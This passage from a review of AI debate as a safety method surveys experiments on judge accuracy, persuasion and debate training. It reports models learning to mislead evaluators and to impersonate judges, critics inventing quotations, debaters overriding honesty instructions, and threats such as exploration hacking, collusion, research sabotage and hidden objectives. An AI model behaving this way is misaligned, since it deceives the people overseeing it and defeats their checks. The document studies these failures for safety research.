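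Several experiments suggest that replies add little once the judge has heard both opening cases. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were as accurate after one round as after two. When Elasky and colleagues removed everything after the opening statements, judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. This is a problem for the 2018 proposal, which relies on replies to expose dishonest objections and narrow a dispute to something the judge can check.

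A quarter of the wrongly decided student debates ended after a single round, which is some evidence that replies can matter. Skilled human debaters may use later rounds better than AI models not trained to do so. Kenton and colleagues suggest that training might teach models to use the extra rounds to attack their opponent's earlier claims. But the debaters in the two-round comparison had already trained by self-play, and the second round still didn't help their judges.

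## How persuasion and prior belief sway the judge

The judges in the hidden-text experiments had no opinion about the story before the debate began. A person judging a claim about a vaccine or a new technology often has one, and a debater can appeal to it to win. The verdict is then evidence of the truth only if people accept true arguments more readily than false ones, including false ones that support what they already believe.

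### Did people evolve to recognise good arguments?

Mercier and Sperber, the psychologists whose work Modgil drew on, hold that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with others, not for finding things out alone. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, found this fairly convincing. If it is right, weighing two speakers who disagree is close to what human reasoning evolved to do, which favours debate.

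Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, replied that the thesis was obviously false. Suppose a mutation lets one person appreciate a more sophisticated type of argument than anyone else can. That person wins no extra disputes, because nobody else finds such arguments convincing, and may lose some by misjudging what will convince listeners. Producing the new type of argument helps someone win only once many listeners respond to it. Yudkowsky concluded that each improvement in recognising good arguments must have spread for some reason other than winning disputes. He added that if arguments served only to persuade, the ones people find convincing would be no use for building a spaceship.

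Ngo replied that he had not meant that reasoning was arbitrary. He thought it developed through a contest in which speakers tried to convince listeners and listeners tried to tell more correct arguments from less correct ones. The two now hold fairly similar views, since both accept that people have some ability to recognise a good argument. The important question for debate is how much pressure that ability can withstand.

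Yudkowsky expects a person's judgement of arguments to fail when an AI optimizes strongly for that person's approval. He imagines an AI that produces sentences and a person who rates each one from 1 to 100. Even if the AI optimizes only for a high rating on its next sentence and never tampers with the rating system, the person's defences against bad arguments evolved against other people. An AI that searches much harder than any person for highly rated sentences would find some that exploit weaknesses no human speaker had discovered.

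He supports this with a simple statistical model in which an argument's rating, *U*, is the sum of its real quality, *V*, and the amount by which it seems better than it is, *D*. If *V* and *D* are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, an argument with rating *u* has an expected quality of *u* × var(*V*)/(var(*V*) + var(*D*)). When both variances are 1, an argument rated 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. When the variance of *D* is 10 instead, an argument rated 11 has an expected quality of only 1. The top-rated arguments are still better than average, but much worse than they look. If ratings are especially unreliable for some kinds of argument, a search for high ratings will favour those kinds. Early search engines had this problem. Counting the word "omelet" was a good way to find recipes until spammers filled their pages with it.

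The AI in this example has no opponent. One participant in the discussion accepted Yudkowsky's argument but saw it as a reason to use debate, because an opponent could help people judge more complex arguments before their judgement failed. Another objected that debate works well for a game like Go because everyone knows the rules and how to score the board, so the players only have to search for good moves. Nobody has complete rules for good arguments, and two debaters would both search for the judge's weaknesses. An opponent therefore helps only if exposing a trick is easier than performing it. Engels and colleagues found that judges generally did no worse when the debaters were more capable, but AI models played every role in that experiment, and none was far more persuasive than humans.

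### Persuasion on questions with no right answer

Language models can be highly persuasive in one-on-one conversations, especially when they tailor their arguments to a person's background, as Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Persuasiveness helps a judge only if true accounts are more convincing than false ones.

Lying means asserting something one believes to be false, but debate experiments usually treat the debater with the false answer as the dishonest one. A debater that sincerely believed a wrong answer might defend it as well as its opponent defended the truth. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, therefore measured what the debaters believed. They asked four AI models 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. Each model answered every question five times, and the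 researchers counted its most common answer as its belief. They dropped any question on which a model changed its answer when they reworded it, which left 145.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model than the debaters, judged these debates instead of a person. All four debaters had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed. GPT-5-chat then compared arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own belief, without being told which were which. It more often preferred the arguments against the debater's belief, particularly for their clarity and relevance. An argument that looks better by itself can evidently still lose the debate. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, but they acknowledge that this explanation comes from human psychology and may not apply to AI.

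The researchers also compared debates in which both sides wrote at the same time with debates in which they took turns. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain in every pairing of models except one. The second speaker sees the first speaker's latest argument before replying and also has the last word, and both advantages are unrelated to which side is right.

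Before some debates, the researchers described the judge to an AI debater as someone likely to disagree with it, and let it choose a side. The debaters often abandoned their own view for the one the judge seemed to hold. They seldom did so when they had no description of the judge.

Carro and colleagues take the advantage of sincere arguments as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This evidence is weak, because the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reached the same verdict on a question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models debated or which sides they took. All the models probably learned from similar material, so the position a debater believed may often have been the one the judge already favoured. If so, the results reflect the judge's opinion more than the difficulty of lying. The questions also had no right answers, so nobody could check the verdicts for accuracy.

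### Why researchers ask for the judge's view first

Suppose 58 of 100 judges choose the true answer after a debate. If 58 had already chosen it beforehand, the debate may have achieved nothing. If only 41 had, the net gain is 17, but the debate could have corrected 17 judges and misled none, or corrected 40 and misled 23. In the second case, the debaters often persuaded people of falsehoods, and the method would be dangerous for anyone who started out right.

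Testing a separate group without a debate would give only a starting average, while asking the same people before and after the debate shows who changed their mind and in which direction. However, asking beforehand may make people more reluctant to change their answer, because they have just committed to it.

### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues based their own experiment on COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong opinions. They selected 68 judges from a pool of 650 people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds over whether a claim was true, citing sources, and the judge could question both. In consultancy, one copy argued for a randomly assigned side.

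| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped judges with mainstream views most. These judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while sceptics were only 4.7 points more accurate. Compared with the judges' own first answers, however, debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The gaps differed because consultancy made judges with mainstream views less accurate. It would be unwise to rely on the 4.7-point gap, because the paper's main text gives p = 0.2 and calls it not significant, while a figure caption gives p < 0.01.

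The two groups were about equally accurate at the start, so their general views on COVID-19 barely affected their answers. Even someone who rightly believes that masks work may wrongly reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks protect less well than surgical ones. The experiment therefore shows that debate can help people with strong opinions on a subject, but it is a weaker test of whether debate can overcome an opinion that leads someone to the wrong answer. Judges' confidence ratings give some evidence on this, as debate corrected 61.5% of mistaken first answers when the rating was below about 40 out of 100, but only 33.3% when it was above 70.

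The judges' stated confidence was also more accurate after debates than after consultancies. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a person gives a claim and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they did worse than if they had always said 50%.

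There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies, but participants completed an average of 8.8 debates each, which implies that only about 51 people judged any debates. One person's verdicts are likely to resemble each other, as are different people's verdicts on the same claim, so the results are less certain than 448 separate judgements would be. When the researchers allowed for repeated judgements by the same person, they found no clear evidence that the effect of debate, compared with consultancy, depended on a judge's views (p = 0.13). All the claims concerned a single subject, and all the participants came from the United States.

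### Debates about unfamiliar science

In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues chose topics on which people's general beliefs would suggest an answer. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. Each false statement fitted a false general belief. For example, a person who thinks that nobody can photograph a black hole will find it plausible that researchers gave up trying in 2020. The researchers asked participants for their general belief before asking them the specific question. They kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal.

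Ninety-two people answered a question, read a debate about it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028, corrected for multiple tests). Another 80 people questioned a lone consultant, and their accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%. The consultant nevertheless raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 among those who read a debate.

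Each person judged only one debate, so the 92 verdicts are independent, but the sample is small enough that the margin of error on the final accuracy is about ten points either way. The experiment is good evidence that the judges improved, but it can't rule out that people who read such debates end up no more accurate than if they had guessed. It also doesn't firmly establish that debate (57.6%) leaves people more accurate than consultancy (48.75%), because with groups of this size, chance would produce a difference at least this large more than one time in five.

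The people with false general beliefs improved most. Of these 45 people, 9 gave the right answer before the debate and 20 did after it. Among the 47 people with true general beliefs, the number rose from 29 to 33. Neither change is statistically significant by itself, and the first group had more room to improve. Even so, 25 of the 45 people with false general beliefs still gave the false answer after hearing an AI argue for the true one.

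Another 89 people answered a new question on the same subject after the debate, and their improvement was not significant. Carro and colleagues still conclude that the benefit seems to carry over, because these people's final accuracy (58.4%) almost matched that of the people asked about the debated question (57.6%). But the data are compatible with either group being more than 13 points more accurate than the other, so the two figures could easily be close by chance. The experiment therefore does not show whether the judges learned anything beyond the answer.

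The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them. They recruited about 690 people for their five human experiments and kept 507 responses after excluding participants who failed an attention check or finished too quickly.

### What an opponent changes

Both studies recorded the judges' first answers, so readers can calculate from the published percentages how many judges changed their minds in each direction.

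| Format | Mistaken judges who were corrected | Correct judges who were misled |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Unfamiliar science, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Unfamiliar science, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate did not correct a larger share of mistaken judges than consultancy did in either study. Its advantage was that fewer judges who were already right were persuaded of the wrong answer. This is likely because a lone consultant who defends a falsehood faces no opponent who knows better.

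The COVID-19 study also shows how often a single AI consultant can change people's minds. The consultant succeeded 75% of the time when it argued for the truth to someone who had given the wrong answer, and 51% of the time when it argued for a falsehood to someone who had given the right answer. People therefore do respond to the truth of an argument, but an AI without an opponent could still talk them out of a correct answer about half the time.

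Neither study included a group who answered twice with nothing in between. Some people may change a hesitant answer just because someone asks again, so the debaters may not have caused every change in the table.

### AI models as judges with opinions

AI judges would make debate much cheaper, so both teams also tested whether AI judges respond like people. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of their human participants, including age, politics and views on COVID-19, and had it judge debates as those people. With these personas, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters also saw the description and 77.3% when they didn't. Without a persona, it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human judges' 70.1%.

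The persona-based judges did not closely reproduce the verdicts of the people they imitated, agreeing with them 66.1% of the time. Two judges with accuracies of 78.5% and 70.1% would agree about 61.5% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. The personas made GPT-4o more accurate for some reason, but that improvement is weak evidence of how the actual people would respond to a debate.

Carro and colleagues got mixed results when AI models judged the debates about science. The first row of the table below shows the only statistically significant improvement among the models they tested without an assigned belief.

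| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

Most of these models could already answer many of the questions correctly, probably from their training data, so a debate had little to add and could easily confuse them. To imitate people with false beliefs, the researchers instructed the models to hold a true or false view of each subject. Debate then pushed Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further towards whichever view it had been given. With a false view, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions told the models to answer from the assigned viewpoint but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The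 results may therefore depend on which instruction influenced a model more, which differs from a person giving up a belief.

A model told to believe something is a poor substitute for a person who believes it. This is a bigger problem for these tests than sample size, because they used roughly 200 to 400 judgements per condition, more than the human experiments did.

### Judges who trust the AI

A judge can also have an opinion about the AI itself. Someone who knows which answer a generally reliable system gave may look for reasons to agree with it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this by telling people that an AI model was right most of the time but not always. Its answers were right 75% of the time, so a person who always agreed with it would score 75%.

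In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored higher by always agreeing with the model. On average, they moved strongly towards its answers, although less strongly when it was wrong. In 72 conversations, people ended up rejecting a wrong answer from the model. In 40 of those, they worked out the right answer by questioning it in different ways or caught it contradicting itself, which a more capable system might not do.

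In the second study, 106 freelancers each worked on 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, again no better than agreeing with GPT-4 every time. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. These are old models, and neither study staged a debate, but the results are a reason to hide from the judge which answer the AI prefers. The judge would not normally know this in a debate between two copies of one system.

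Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. On general-knowledge questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were right less often. One explanation is that successful participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. That is a sensible way to score well, but it doesn't involve checking the chatbot's answers, so it would fail if the chatbot were wrong about something the person didn't know.

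### Attempts to correct the judge

Showing people the case for both answers is the remedy closest to debate. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, half of the 192 participants read an argument for each answer before talking to the model. This made no significant difference to how much they improved overall, but it did make them less inclined to follow the model, and they were more accurate when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned to compare accuracy when the model was wrong, so that result needs repeating. But Kenton and colleagues found much the same with AI judges, which were less likely to accept a wrong answer when an opponent argued against it.

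In the second study, half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Experts thought each list for a wrong answer had at least one question that would probably lead people in the right direction. But the freelancers who received the lists scored 73%, compared with 74% for the others. The study was large enough that it would probably have detected an eight-point improvement. A person who already trusts an AI may not benefit much from having the same AI suggest what to check.

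Carro and colleagues tested whether several judges would do better than one. After the experiment, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's majority answer. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards (p = .028). When they gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. These were the highest final accuracies for any method with human judges, though discussion groups had reached about the same level before they began to talk.

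Voting helps only if the judges are more often right than wrong. If each of three judges is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). This is 78% when *p* is 70%, but only 41% when *p* is 44%. The experiment followed this pattern. Groups in which most people began with a true general belief reached the right answer 83.3% of the time after the debate, compared with 41.7% for groups in which most began with a false one. A panel drawn from people who share a misconception could therefore be less reliable than one of its members.

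Discussing the debate did not clearly make judges more accurate. In one experiment, groups of people talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a gain that may be due to chance.

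Discussion can make a panel of AI judges less accurate, because judges in the minority often give in to the majority. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, a copy in the minority changed its answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a copy in the majority. Copies with the right answer gave in more readily than copies with the wrong one, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels of seven judges that used different AI models and personas. The researchers varied the models and personas together, so it is unclear which made the difference.

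A simpler remedy is to act only on the judge's confident verdicts. Among people who had read a debate about the question they were answering, 61.3% were right overall, but 75.0% were right among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more. That threshold would leave nearly three-quarters of the questions undecided. Relying on confidence would also be risky after a conversation with a single AI, which made people much more confident but no more accurate.

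## What training a debater to win produces

Irving and colleagues designed debate as a training method, hoping that a system rewarded for winning would learn to give true answers because true answers win. The training should therefore be judged by how often the system's own answers are true, whereas a debate held to settle one question needs only a correct verdict. Michael pointed out in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that experiments up to then had made the judge more accurate, but the goal is a more accurate model.

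### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, each attempt gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In a debate, the judge's verdicts determine the reward. If the judge votes eight times and picks Alice six times, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. The experiments that train debaters use an AI judge because training requires far more verdicts than people could give.

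In self-play, one model learns both debaters' roles. OpenAI compared this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered Go by playing against itself. As the model improves, so does its opponent, so nobody has to keep inventing harder exercises. But the win rate may hardly change while both sides improve, so researchers also match the current model against earlier versions of itself.

Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random mistakes to cancel out over many debates, but consistent mistakes do not. If a judge is too easily impressed by a confident tone, confident arguments score higher whether or not they are right, and training produces more of them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well without doing what the developer wanted.

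### Training on approval alone

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when a model is trained to win approval and nobody argues against it. They trained two small models, one on QuALITY questions and one on programming problems. After training, 35 freelancers saw the passage and the model's argument and had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a QuALITY question was right. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it.

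| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, from people's verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, from general preferences between AI answers | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, from two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

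The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The models' answers became hardly any more accurate, but people approved of them more often. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The reading model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote less readable programs that passed the simple tests people tend to run.

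These results are from old, small models, and three minutes is very little time to check an argument about a long passage. Wen and colleagues also trained the programming model on a stand-in for human approval, rewarding it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem because the students checked programs in much the same way. Still, nobody had asked either model to mislead anyone.

### Training debaters against each other

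In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, also from 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to debate against an opponent. The debates were about stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could not read. The model wrote two versions of its opening speech and two follow-ups to each, giving four possible endings. The judge's confidence in the debater at each ending determined the reward. If one opening led to endings with 70% and 50% confidence, and the other to endings with 45% and 35%, their rewards would be the averages, 0.6 and 0.4, and training would make the first opening more likely.

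The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before this training, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Consultants trained without an opponent also became more persuasive. The judge sided with them about half the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate.

The two groups learned different habits. After training, debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before. Consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated the first. When Arnesen and colleagues replaced the judge with an untrained GPT-4o, the debaters that had done well with the first judge did well again (correlation 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had partly learned the first judge's quirks. Replies had not helped the first judge, so training against an opponent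 probably worked because an unsupported claim is easier to notice beside a well-supported one.

Training the debaters to win made their debates more informative. But they had to defend whichever answer they received, right or wrong, so the experiment couldn't show whether this training would make the model's own answers more truthful.

### Letting the system choose its answer

To measure that, researchers have to let the system choose what to defend. The debaters can argue over a single proposal, as Elasky and colleagues had a proposer and a critic do, or each can propose an answer and the judge picks the better one. A single proposal tends to produce more useful disagreement, because two copies of a model often propose much the same solution and end up arguing over details.

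Wells and colleagues tested the single-proposal version in 2026 on competition mathematics. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model played both proposer and critic, and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. In Carro and colleagues' summary, mathematical accuracy improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, accuracy on new problems fell between that of a proposer trained without a critic and that of one trained with a reward for each correct answer. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, the methods performed about equally well.

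The critic earned its reward by getting solutions rejected, even correct ones. In the longer version of the game, it learned to call a solution correct at first and then call it wrong in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solutions kept improving. A proposer can still improve as long as the judge accepts its correct solutions more often than its wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. If half the solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy is only 54%, but a correct solution is five times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one. The early results are only suggestive because each method was run once.

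In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test at Google DeepMind with more capable models and harder problems. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

| Source of the proposer's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
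|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a criticism | 74.7% |
| Program checks the final answer | 77.3% |

With a critic, the proposer's accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters more than the critic's two-point gain. Without one, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, and 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Stable accuracy would be valuable on questions without known answers, where a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training. However, the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate training stable, so slower learning may explain part of the delay in reward hacking.

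The critic exploited the judge in this experiment too. In preliminary runs, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, until the researchers limited criticisms to at most 150 words. The limit kept the game balanced but left little room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge so it probably couldn't solve the problems itself, the critic invented quotations and wrote in capital letters. Letting the proposer reply made this judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

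Training also overrode the debaters' instructions. A proposer told to give wrong answers went back to solving the problems correctly, because right answers won more often. A critic told to confirm correct solutions stopped doing so, because it got more reward for objecting. Telling a debater to be honest therefore does little to keep it honest if the judge rewards dishonesty.

It is unclear whether the critic has to learn. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by sampling 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution, then favouring those that scored best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate, but favouring the most effective criticisms brought no significant further gain. The main test covered only 28 questions, and choosing among samples is not the same as training. Kenton and colleagues, however, found in preliminary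 runs that a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. If Arcadia's result holds in real training, the benefit comes mostly from having a critic, and self-play matters less than the 2018 proposal assumed.

### The four claims of a safety case

These experiments measure accuracy on problems with known answers. To rely on a trained debater elsewhere, a developer needs an argument that connects its success in training to its behaviour in use. Buhl and colleagues sketch such an argument, called a safety case, for a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger Buhl and colleagues consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

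| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by playing differently. | A proof that models with realistic computing power can reach it, rewards that have levelled off, and exploration guarantees |
| 2. At that equilibrium, errors are rare. | A proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument, and tests showing that people judge the final disputes without large systematic errors |
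| 3. The error rate does not drift once the system is in use. | Evidence that the developers keep debating its work and retrain it often enough |
| 4. The remaining errors are tolerable. | An analysis of how many bad actions serious harm would take, and a calculation showing that the agent can't take that many |

An exploration guarantee is evidence that the debaters haven't missed large rewards by not trying good strategies. It is necessary because training can reinforce only what a model does. Suppose Bob knows an objection that would defeat many of Alice's answers but never raises it. He loses debates he could have won, and rewards level off as if both debaters were playing their best. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking.

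Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to check whether a debater is holding back. Developers could keep Alice unchanged and train Bob further. If her reward hardly fell, that would be some evidence that she had not been holding back, though the test would fail if Bob was holding back too. Developers could also have a trusted model make many attempts and use the best ones to estimate how much reward the debaters should be able to reach. These are early ideas, and Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to get a reliable guarantee.

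Kenton and colleagues collected some of the evidence needed for the first claim. They matched proposers and critics from different stages of training against each other and found no consistent improvement after about 40% of the run. This suggests that learning had levelled off, but exploration hacking could produce the same pattern.

The second claim depends on the judge. Since people can't judge every debate during training, Buhl and colleagues assume an AI that simulates human verdicts. Developers would have to show that people judge well and that the AI simulates them accurately. They can compare people's verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but people may have different biases on questions whose answers nobody can check. The safety case also uses prover-estimator debate, which doesn't penalize a debater for using a word in different senses in different sub-claims, as in the iceberg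 debate.

The third claim relies on retraining. Every answer the system gives and every action it takes in use would be debated, and the developers would regularly update the system on the results. This works only if a few mistakes between updates can't do much damage. Where one bad action could be catastrophic, developers would need separate evidence that the system's good behavior in training would continue in use.

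For the fourth claim, suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run with an average error rate of 0.1%, or ten errors per run. If sabotage takes 100 errors, the agent could still commit it in one run out of ten by making 100 errors in that run and none in the others. Developers therefore need to know how errors cluster as well as how common they are. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error is as harmful as it could be. They reset the data centre so that small errors in separate runs can't add up to one act of sabotage, and they would use a paper only if it passed several debates in a row.

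### Collusion and hidden objectives

Two copies of one system might cooperate against the judge. The scoring discourages this, because Bob loses the reward for exposing Alice's lie if he stays silent. Training should therefore teach him to speak up. But if he never raises the objection during training, training can't reinforce it, and the judge sees a debate that Alice seems to have won fairly. The simulated judge could also join in by misreporting what people would decide. Buhl and colleagues also consider that separate runs of a system might coordinate without exchanging messages, since they share the same model.

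A debater can also mislead without lying, breaking a rule or getting help from its opponent. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that there are usually several honest ways to win a correct verdict. The debater can choose which true claims to present and how to frame and order them. It can use this freedom to pursue an objective that the judge isn't assessing.

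Suppose a manager asks whether the company should replace an outdated program. The right answer is yes, and there are ten good reasons. The debater presents the three that also make one supplier look attractive. The opponent can't refute any of them. The manager reaches the right verdict but comes away preferring a supplier whose merits nobody has debated.

Holland and colleagues describe this as a choice among strategies that perform well enough. The debater has a task objective, such as winning, and a hidden one. It considers every strategy that meets some standard on the task, and picks among them partly by how well they serve the hidden objective. If the standard is a 90% chance of winning, and three honest cases have a 95%, 93% and 91% chance, it can use whichever best serves the hidden objective. Those chances are so close that the choice would be hard to detect from the record of verdicts.

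In a mathematical model based on doubly-efficient debate, the rules have to tolerate small inaccuracies in a debater's estimates, so a debater can slant each estimate slightly without losing. The slant in one round conveys very little information, but the information adds up over many rounds. Checking for a consistent slant across rounds reduces this freedom but gives the judge more work. The argument shows that debate leaves room for hidden objectives, but it gives no evidence that trained debaters have them.

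### Truthfulness and alignment

A system is aligned if it does what people want. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael rejects the argument that a truthful system would also solve alignment. People who make this argument say that anyone could ask the system what the right thing to do was and get a truthful answer, but Michael objects that nobody knows how to supply the training signal for such answers.

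One obstacle is what Michael calls the specification gap, the difference between what a person asks for and what the person wants. Suppose someone asks an AI to delete old files from a computer. A judge who sees only the request can check that the old files are gone, but doesn't know that the person wanted to keep the family photographs. The developer could let users judge the debates themselves, but users value different things, and a debater has to know a person's values to know which arguments are relevant. An AI trained to stand in for the judge would have to represent all these users. Michael thinks it is easier to agree on common standards for what counts as true.

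People can also be wrong about what they want, or want something only because somebody manipulated them. Michael calls this the idealization gap. The ideal judge would be a version of the person who had reflected carefully, but no such judge is available.

Michael proposes experiments in which people first state what they want, then reflect on it with an AI's help and revise their request. The revision counts as an improvement if they later agree that they had been mistaken. He concedes that an AI could manipulate someone into saying this, so researchers would have to work out when that judgement is reliable.

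Buhl and colleagues limit their safety case to research questions without value judgements, which avoids much of this problem. Even for these questions, they list as an open question how far honest answers would lead to aligned actions.
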